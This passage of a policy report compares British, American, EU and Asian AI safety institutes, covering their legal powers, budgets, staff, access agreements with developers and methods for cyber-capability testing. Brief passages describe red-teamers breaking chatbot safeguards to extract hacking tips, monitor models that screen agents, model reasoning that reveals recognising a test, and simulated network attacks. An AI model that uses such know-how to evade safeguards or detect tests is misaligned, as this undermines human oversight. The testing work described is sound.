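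On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone.

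The legal authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. In the letter, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, he cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach a "military-intelligence end user", which is the test in section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. HEAL Security reports that he also invoked a section of the act on interim controls for emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked the department to confirm both provisions.

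Commerce had often sent such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Export law deals with transfers of technology, and a Fable user receives answers to questions without getting the model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) therefore questioned whether the law covers use alone. The directive also fitted badly with the administration's stated policy. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that its voluntary testing framework did not authorise mandatory licensing.

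Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, which left the legal question unresolved. About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure had already regained access to Mythos. In return, Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

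CAISI, as the institute was then called, had no formal part in the order. Amazon gave the warning, and BIS held the licensing power. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. CAISI's testers may have done some of that analysis, but Gold's account of the settlement does not mention them. Their absence from the public record matters because the central question in the dispute was whether Fable's safeguards were easier to break than those of rival models, and they could have tested this. A published comparison would have given outsiders some way to judge the order.

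### Bills that would create a power to stop a model

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute, according to the EIN Presswire release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, contains such a process, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

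A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, with a new finding for each renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not prevent another order like the one in June. Lutnick's stated ground for that order was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later secretary could argue that export controls on that ground fall outside the act.

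The summary gives the institute no role. A new under secretary for AI security would write the rules and license private "independent verification organisations", which would continuously assess the largest developers and refer any imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours. The American AI Security Act would also bypass the institute. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

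None of this is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's draft before that date, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Trahan, his Democratic partner, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

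### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has written its institute into law. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. The Act does not require the minister to run the institute, so a later minister could legally stop doing so.

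The minister holds the powers over companies. Developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry. If officials suspect a breach, they can demand documents, inspect the company's offices and order the company to stop the breach. The institute may help with the technical side of these duties. The highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

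Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not mention the Japanese institute. The act created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government policy, but it sets no penalties for those that don't. Article 16 requires the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance. The government could ask the institute to examine the AI model involved, but the act would not penalize a company for refusing access.

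### The EU AI Office

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office supervises, have applied since August 2025, and the Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It normally begins by requesting documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may then discuss remedies with the developer before requiring changes, restricting sales or ordering a recall. Refusing access can itself lead to a fine. The Commission formally takes these decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

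The AI Office still has no power to approve models before release. Developers can put a model on the market before answering the office's questions about it, and those whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. UK AISI, which relies on voluntary cooperation, may well see a new model before the AI Office begins to examine it. But if a developer stops cooperating, UK AISI, unlike the AI Office, has no legal power to compel it.

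### The case for a statutory footing

Permanence and power can exist separately. H.R. 9363 would protect an institute that could not compel anyone, while Lutnick's order stopped two models without formally using the institute. Permanence is easier to justify than power, because an institute needs years to train testers and earn the trust of security agencies, and a legislature can protect it without making it a regulator. Although a statute cannot guarantee a good budget, H.R. 9363 would make neglect visible by requiring an annual report to Congress on the centre's money, goals and staffing gaps.

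The power to compel developers matters most when one refuses a test or disputes a finding. But detailed laws go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods produced equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to amend the act to cover them. H.R. 9363 avoids this problem by leaving officials to define the systems it covers and update the definition.

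Developers may also be less candid with a body that can act against them, which is an argument for leaving the American institute without powers. The June order weakens that argument. The institute cannot punish anyone, but it belongs to a department whose secretary shut down two models within hours, so developers already have reason to be careful about what they reveal. The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 would reassure them more than the institute's lack of powers does now. The clause would need an exception for immediate danger, since a government could hardly ignore such a danger after learning of it from a voluntary test. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and time limits could govern that exception, so that developers would know in advance when their disclosures could be used against them.

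## Budgets, pay and staff in Britain and the United States

Britain spends several times as much on its AI institute as the United States does. Press estimates of the ratio range from almost six to about eight, partly because they are based on different sums.

### The British budget

The £100 million ministers announced in April 2023 was start-up money for the taskforce, not an annual testing budget. When they turned the taskforce into an institute that November, they promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

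The best annual figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute until July 2026. DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets several years ahead, added £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was the institute's whole budget for the following four years. In its research plans of October 2025, DSIT (2025) divided it into £60 million a year, slightly less than in 2025/26. Mint mistakenly presents the £240 million as money the institute got in 2025, alongside an annual budget of about £66 million.

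| Sum | Announced | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | Start-up funding for the taskforce |
| £66 million | April 2025 | 2025/26 |
| £240 million | June 2025 | 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year |
| £120 million | October 2026 | Not stated |

Government teams rarely have their funding set out four years ahead. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day budgets only until 2028–29 but capital budgets until 2029–30, and research counts as capital in British public accounts. DSIT described the £60 million as enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, however, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about 16 per cent less than the institute's £66 million did in 2025–26. DSIT also called its figures a guide and remained free to move money away from programmes it considered to be performing poorly.

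The Budget of October 2026 changed this outlook. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises an additional £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum in the Budget. The Treasury's announcement gives a three-year period for another institute's money but no period for the £120 million. Spread over the three years from 2027/28, the addition would raise the institute's annual budget to £100 million. A longer period would mean a smaller annual increase, and if ministers provided the money all at once, the institute could not safely use it for permanent salaries.

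### The American budget

The US institute has to wait for Congress to approve its funding every year. The Commerce Department sends NIST's request to the White House budget office, the president sends a budget to Congress, and committees in both chambers write their own versions before Congress passes an appropriations act. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, but the act is often late. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported on 27 March 2026 that the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan for a year that was almost half over. Managers can hardly promise researchers jobs until they know how much money they will have.

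The institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The figure comes from the joint explanatory statement, in which congressional negotiators tell agencies how to use an appropriation. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to" $10 million to the institute. The institute can also benefit indirectly from the larger sum, since NIST's other AI scientists work on measurement methods that the institute's testers can use.

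NIST's total budget rose by $690 million in fiscal 2026 to $1.85 billion, but according to Gates and Szakal, $663 million of that total was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. The money for NIST's own research fell by about $13 million to $844 million. NIST planned to protect emerging technologies and cybersecurity and cut its other fields instead, so the institute's funding may not have fallen. But any large transfer to the institute would have to come from laboratories whose budgets were already shrinking.

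Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has also received a $10 million loan, split across two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal computer systems. The loan brings the institute's funding for the year to about $15 million. A two-year loan can pay for test infrastructure but is a poor way to fund permanent posts.

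Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources", and ABC News reports that OpenAI had also asked policymakers to increase the institute's resources. According to Transformer, Obernolte's $100 million amendment to H.R. 9363 conflicted with a House rule that barred the committee from authorising more than the bill's $20 million, a ceiling set by the appropriators.

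### Comparing the two budgets

ABC News puts the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, ABC's figure is right for the 2026/27 British budget, while Transformer's figure of "almost six times" fits the previous year's £66 million and the American total including the loan.

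| British sum | In dollars | American sum | British sum as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (2026/27) | $80 million | $10 million, appropriation only | 8.0 |
| £66 million (2025/26) | $89 million | $10 million, appropriation only | 8.9 |
| £60 million (2026/27) | $80 million | $15 million, with the loan | 5.4 |
| £66 million (2025/26) | $89 million | $15 million, with the loan | 5.9 |
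| £100 million (if the new money covers three years) | $134 million | $10 million, appropriation only | 13.4 |

These ratios compare figures that cover different things. Britain's AI Security Institute funds outside researchers as well as its own, and says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. The American figure excludes any free support the US institute gets from the rest of NIST. The gap in testing capacity is probably smaller than eight to one, but still large.

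### How many people the money buys

The British institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. By July 2026 it had more than 100 and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). This count excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams, so the technical share of its whole staff is unclear. Dividing £60 million by 100 gives an upper limit of £600,000 for each technical employee. Most of that is not pay, because the same money has to cover grants, equipment and everyone else's salary.

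Transformer says that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one. With almost six times the money, it would have less than twice as much to spend per employee. Britain has used most of the extra money to hire more people, so separate teams can work on biology, cyber attacks and safeguards at the same time. A small institute has to take its testers off one job when a developer suddenly offers access to a new model.

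### Pay and hiring rules

The British institute adds an allowance for technical skill because ordinary civil service salaries would be far below market rates. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, depending on seniority. At the top of the range, the allowance made up more than half the package. The range probably stopped at £145,000 because the Treasury's 2023 guidance on senior pay required a minister's approval for salaries of £150,000 or more.

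The institute could afford to pay more. Paying 100 technical staff the top rate would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and payroll tax, about a quarter of the annual budget. The limit on what it can offer a leading researcher therefore comes mostly from government pay rules, and the extra £120 million will not remove that limit unless ministers also relax the rules.

NIST has its own system of broad pay bands, which gives managers more freedom over starting salaries than the General Schedule, the standard federal scale. The usual ceiling is a little under $200,000. The top British package converts to about $195,000, so the two governments can offer senior specialists nearly the same amount. But the American institute's $10 million appropriation also limits how many people it can hire. Fifty people at the ceiling would use up the whole sum, leaving nothing for benefits, computing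 or travel.

Both institutes recruit from outside government. The British one has hired from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories, and it can also take people on secondment, so they can work for the government temporarily without giving up their old job. DSIT brings in outside specialists through an Expert Exchange Programme and has set up a team to find AI talent. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows NIST to borrow staff from universities and non-profits, but not from companies, for two years, extendable to four. Someone who works for an AI developer normally has to resign and join the government. Most federal jobs are also open only to American citizens. The British civil service accepts Irish and Commonwealth citizens for most posts, which widens its choice of candidates considerably because AI research is such an international profession.

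Kratsios told the House committee that he wanted an organisation able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a few years of public service between other jobs. He acknowledged that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. However, the British institute can also attract researchers by offering access to several developers' unreleased models, which no single developer can do.

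### Who leads the British institute

The British institute's leaders come from government, technology companies and universities. Ian Hogarth, who ran the taskforce, is the chair. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025 and still had that title in June 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

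These titles suggest a fairly clear division of work. The director manages a team of civil servants, the three technical leaders decide how to test models and what to research, and the chair speaks for the institute to ministers and the industry. The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio and people from national security. It can't dismiss an executive or refuse a budget, as a company's board can, because the institute is part of a department and its staff ultimately answer to ministers.

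In mid-2026 Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could report a test result to the prime minister without going through the layers of officials in this structure. But this depended on her staying in the role and on the prime minister wanting to keep her.

In the United States, the director of NIST is also the institute's acting director, following two departures in 2026. NIST's budget is more than a hundred times as large as the institute's.

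### Computing power

The British institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in the AI Research Resource (a group of public supercomputers) and in a programme to build an exascale machine (one that can perform a billion billion calculations a second). Isambard-AI, one of the public supercomputers, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and the Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the whole resource.

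The £1.5 billion equals 25 years of the institute's budget, but the institute doesn't own these machines. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes the resource as free public computing for researchers, businesses and start-ups, so the institute shares it with them. Priority access helps most when the institute has to run an open-weight model or train small models for research on safeguards, and is of little use for a closed model, which normally stays on its developer's servers.

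Testing a model takes a lot of computing time, because the model may solve a hard task only after many attempts or hours of work. If an institute sets a model 40 tasks, allows ten attempts at each and pays $500 in computing charges per attempt, the test costs $200,000. Ten such tests would cost a fifth of the American institute's appropriation but only about 2.5 per cent of the British institute's budget. Developers may waive the charges, but the institute then depends on them for the amount of testing it can do as well as for access to the model. An institute that saves money by allowing fewer attempts is more likely to underestimate what the model can do.

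The American institute might have more computing power if it moved to another department. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered such a move, and that one candidate is the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and an agreement with AI companies. H.R. 9363 would require a study of moving the institute out of NIST.

### Keeping the people

Neither government can match what developers pay. In 2025 Anthropic often advertised research jobs in San Francisco at $300,000 or more, excluding shares; $300,000 is 50% more than either institute's top rate. Shares can widen the gap greatly when a company is growing fast. The institutes can still attract researchers who want to do public work for a few years, but they will find it harder to keep people who have families, mortgages and an offer from a developer.

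Short terms also require frequent hiring. If technical staff stay for two years on average, an institute with 100 of them must hire 50 a year to remain the same size. New arrivals bring recent knowledge of how developers train and use their models, which goes out of date quickly. But those who leave take their experience of earlier tests with them, including knowledge of mistakes that were never published. A core of permanent staff could preserve that knowledge as others came and went, but they would need a career path with pay rises that do not depend on moving into management.

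Waiting for security clearance takes up part of each fixed-term contract. A researcher on a two-year contract who waits six months for clearance cannot do work that needs secret information for a quarter of the contract. Britain's Security Check normally requires five years' residence in the country, and Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to the most secret material, normally requires ten. These requirements also exclude some foreign specialists whom British nationality rules would otherwise let the institute hire. This is a serious problem for weapons-related tests, which may depend on secret knowledge.

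Few people can lead this work. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and sat on the British taskforce's advisory board in 2023, is now head of AI safety at the American institute. Presumably few of the people who could replace him would accept a federal salary. Irving and Leung are probably also hard to replace in Britain, although the British institute has more than 100 staff and so a better chance of promoting someone from within.

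## How institutes get access to unreleased models

An institute cannot examine an unreleased closed model until the developer gives it access. The two sides usually sign a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what each intends to do. The US institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes such memoranda as not legally binding.

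### The terms of an agreement

Under the 2024 memoranda, the institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement does not define "major" or set a minimum number of days for testing. In practice, the developer has considerable freedom to decide which models the institute sees and when.

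In the simplest form of access, testers use the same interface as paying customers. They send prompts to the developer's servers and receive answers, while the model's parameters stay with the company. This shows what a customer could get from the model, but when the model refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered. To find out, they need a version with weaker safeguards or none. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers "frequently" supply such versions, which implies they do not always do so.

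Testers may also ask to see a model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before giving an answer. These can reveal a plan that the answer leaves out, or show that the model has recognised a test. Developers often hide the full notes from customers, partly because rivals could train their own models on them. For ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, OpenAI let UK AISI read the monitor's policy and the reasoning of the monitor itself, a second model that checked the agent for dangerous requests. With this information, testers can see why an attack failed and adjust the next one, so they find weaknesses faster than an outsider would.

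The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are computer systems the government has approved for secret material. A tester who typed a secret detail about a weapon into an ordinary interface would send it to the company's servers. Testers can use such details on a classified system, but someone first has to make the model available there, which is presumably harder than giving testers a password.

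The time allowed for a test matters as much as the form of access. The voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model, reportedly cut from 90 because of lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Testers can sometimes prove within hours that safeguards fail. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Showing that safeguards hold takes much longer. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and a patient attacker can make thousands of attempts.

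The developer normally gets the results, but others see them too. In the United States, evaluators from other parts of government may join a test and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the institute convenes. In the 2024 announcement, the institute also promised to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies. UK AISI publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain agencies and companies, The New York Times reports.

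Developers decide what to do with the findings. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. Xander Davies, who leads a team at UK AISI that attacks models to find their weaknesses, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* records a ministerial answer that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. The answer includes no examples, so an outsider can't tell whether a typical change is a thorough repair or a filter against one attack.

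### What governments will make public

The UK government decides whether the public learns that a test took place. In January 2026 an MP asked which of four other developers had given UK AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister responsible, Narayan, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government gave no "running commentary" because the information was sensitive for commercial and security reasons. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. This policy protects companies' launch plans, but it also protects developers that refuse access, because the public gets the same answer whether or not a developer gave access.

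The American government has become more secretive. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether the institute could still share its findings publicly. The framework for the new voluntary scheme is also confidential. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show it only to participating companies. Other developers therefore don't know what tests they would face if they joined, and allied governments can't compare the American terms with their own.

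### From the Bletchley promise to signed agreements

In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), Rishi Sunak called the Bletchley deal a "landmark" agreement to test new models before release. In the statement the companies joined, however, the UK government wrote only that it was important to come together to "collaborate on testing".

Within six months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had arguably broken Sunak's version of the promise, though not the looser one they had accepted. In spring 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised reporting by Politico that none of the three had given UK AISI a model before deployment. Only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its most powerful model, that March. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies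 could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

Anthropic gave UK AISI its next important model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before releasing it in June 2024. The American memoranda followed in August, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic could act on the findings before release, but customers could not read them until the institutes published their report in November, about four weeks after the model had gone on sale.

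Google DeepMind, the one company that had kept the promise early on, did not keep it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model in March 2025 and later confirmed that UK AISI had received it only after release. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in 2024. At the summit, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. It had not promised to give an institute every model before release, so the lawmakers could accuse it of secrecy more easily than of refusing a test.

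By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may include tests done after release, so it is unclear how many models the institute tested before release. The total also cannot be compared with the British count of over 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

The three new agreements that month carried out a July 2025 promise to work with the companies to vet models for national security risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The institute had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the OpenAI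 and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". Memoranda of understanding are easy to adapt to new technology, but this also makes it easy for a new government to change their purpose.

Britain has its own set of agreements. Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with UK AISI in December 2025 that covers sharing its proprietary models and data, and joint work on monitoring a model's reasoning. Microsoft signed agreements with the US and UK institutes in May 2026, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes different work under each. Microsoft will work with the US institute to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests, which probe a model for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it. Its work with the UK institute will cover high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with users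 in sensitive situations.

### Access withheld at Washington's request

In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

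On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests, though Claude 3 was an earlier case. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He pointed out that his testers had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release two days later.

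Three weeks afterwards, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a senior official as saying the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. He said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy must have concerned only who tests first, because UK AISI had tested several American models before release. Even then, UK AISI could lose the chance to test a model before launch if the American tests finish late.

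| Model | Developer | Launch | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | None before release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | October 2024 | Before release, jointly with the US institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Only after release |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Before release |
| Mythos | Anthropic | April 2026 | Before release |
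| Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Anthropic and OpenAI | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly on hold until American tests were complete |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 30 September 2026 | Tests under way in October |

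In October Kanishka Narayan, now AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was confident of continued access but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British statute could compel developers that sell in Britain to provide access, but they would face conflicting demands if Washington had told them not to.

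### Why developers agree and what they hold back

Developers get expertise that they cannot easily buy. Microsoft writes that tests for national security risks depend on knowledge "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. Developers also get skilled attackers who look for faults before criminals do, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the product.

AI companies probably also give access because they hope to avoid regulation, or at least shape it. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that the two companies signed the 2024 memoranda just as California's legislature was about to vote on a broad AI bill, though the timing doesn't prove a motive. Sam Altman was more direct in June 2026, after the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. He told staff in a memo that this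 was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would work with the government on a more sustainable approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Even a cooperative developer can withhold much from an institute. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes models, training data and classifiers, the smaller programs that screen a model's requests and answers. The New York Times, however, found that UK AISI's researchers receive no information on how companies train and build their leading models. Both accounts may be right if the companies shared data for a particular project, such as testing the classifiers, but did not share how they trained the main model. Testers who have only the finished model can observe bad behaviour but can seldom trace its cause.

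In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements giving more access to its work to four private organisations that study the behaviour of AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, these testers can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They can also question the engineers. OpenAI linked this access to its commitments under the September accord with President Trump. Neither institute has announced terms this broad, so the private testers may now see more of OpenAI's work than the governments do.

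Refusing an institute has had few consequences for developers in Britain. Google DeepMind received an angry letter over Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept selling the model. Giving access late may even benefit a developer commercially, since it avoids a delay while competitors release their own products. Refusal is riskier in the United States, where the Commerce Department has shown that it can shut a model off. But cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had a testing agreement with the US institute when the department froze its models in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes an anonymous legal expert who warned that voluntary collaboration might suffer if Anthropic believed the government was acting on inaccurate tests.

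### Testing without consent

Institutes don't need to bargain with developers to test open-weight models, and the US institute owes those developers no confidentiality when it publishes results. In autumn 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American models. Testers can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards or examine its internal calculations, which few developers of closed models would allow. They still lack the developer's training records.

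The White House's voluntary scheme does not close this gap. In August 2026 officials told companies that they planned to review only closed models for security risks, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. The exclusion would cover open-weight models from American companies, which officials could ask to test before release, as well as those from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to submit models voluntarily. Early testing is arguably more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the copies after release.

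## How an institute tests a model

One worry about advanced AI models is that they could attack a company's computers without human help. UK AISI tested for this ability in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. The institute's reports on that model and later ones describe most stages of the testing.

### From a risk to a task

An institute can't test every model for every danger. In its first year, the AI Safety Institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available, since they would show most clearly how the technology was developing. Computer attacks are well suited to testing because software can usually check whether a break-in succeeded.

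UK AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a piece of text to prove it got in. By spring 2026 the institute had 95 small cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Each small task tests one skill, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that capture-the-flag challenges are too simple for advanced models and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. The institute therefore builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control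 system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Dividing the attack into steps lets testers give partial credit. A model that gets stuck at step 31 is much closer to being dangerous than one that gets stuck at step 2, though neither takes over the network.

### The human baseline

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. The evidence for the small tasks is better because testers timed experts on more than a third of them and estimated only the rest, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. But only six of these tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the institute has few measured times for those six.

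The institute uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time an expert would need, that the model completes with a chosen reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out, but this check can't reveal errors in the human times, because every model's horizon depends on the same times.

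### Getting the best from a model

A language model by itself only produces text. For a cyber test, engineers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer, shows it the results and lets it try again. UK AISI builds its tests with Inspect, a framework it developed and made public in spring 2024.

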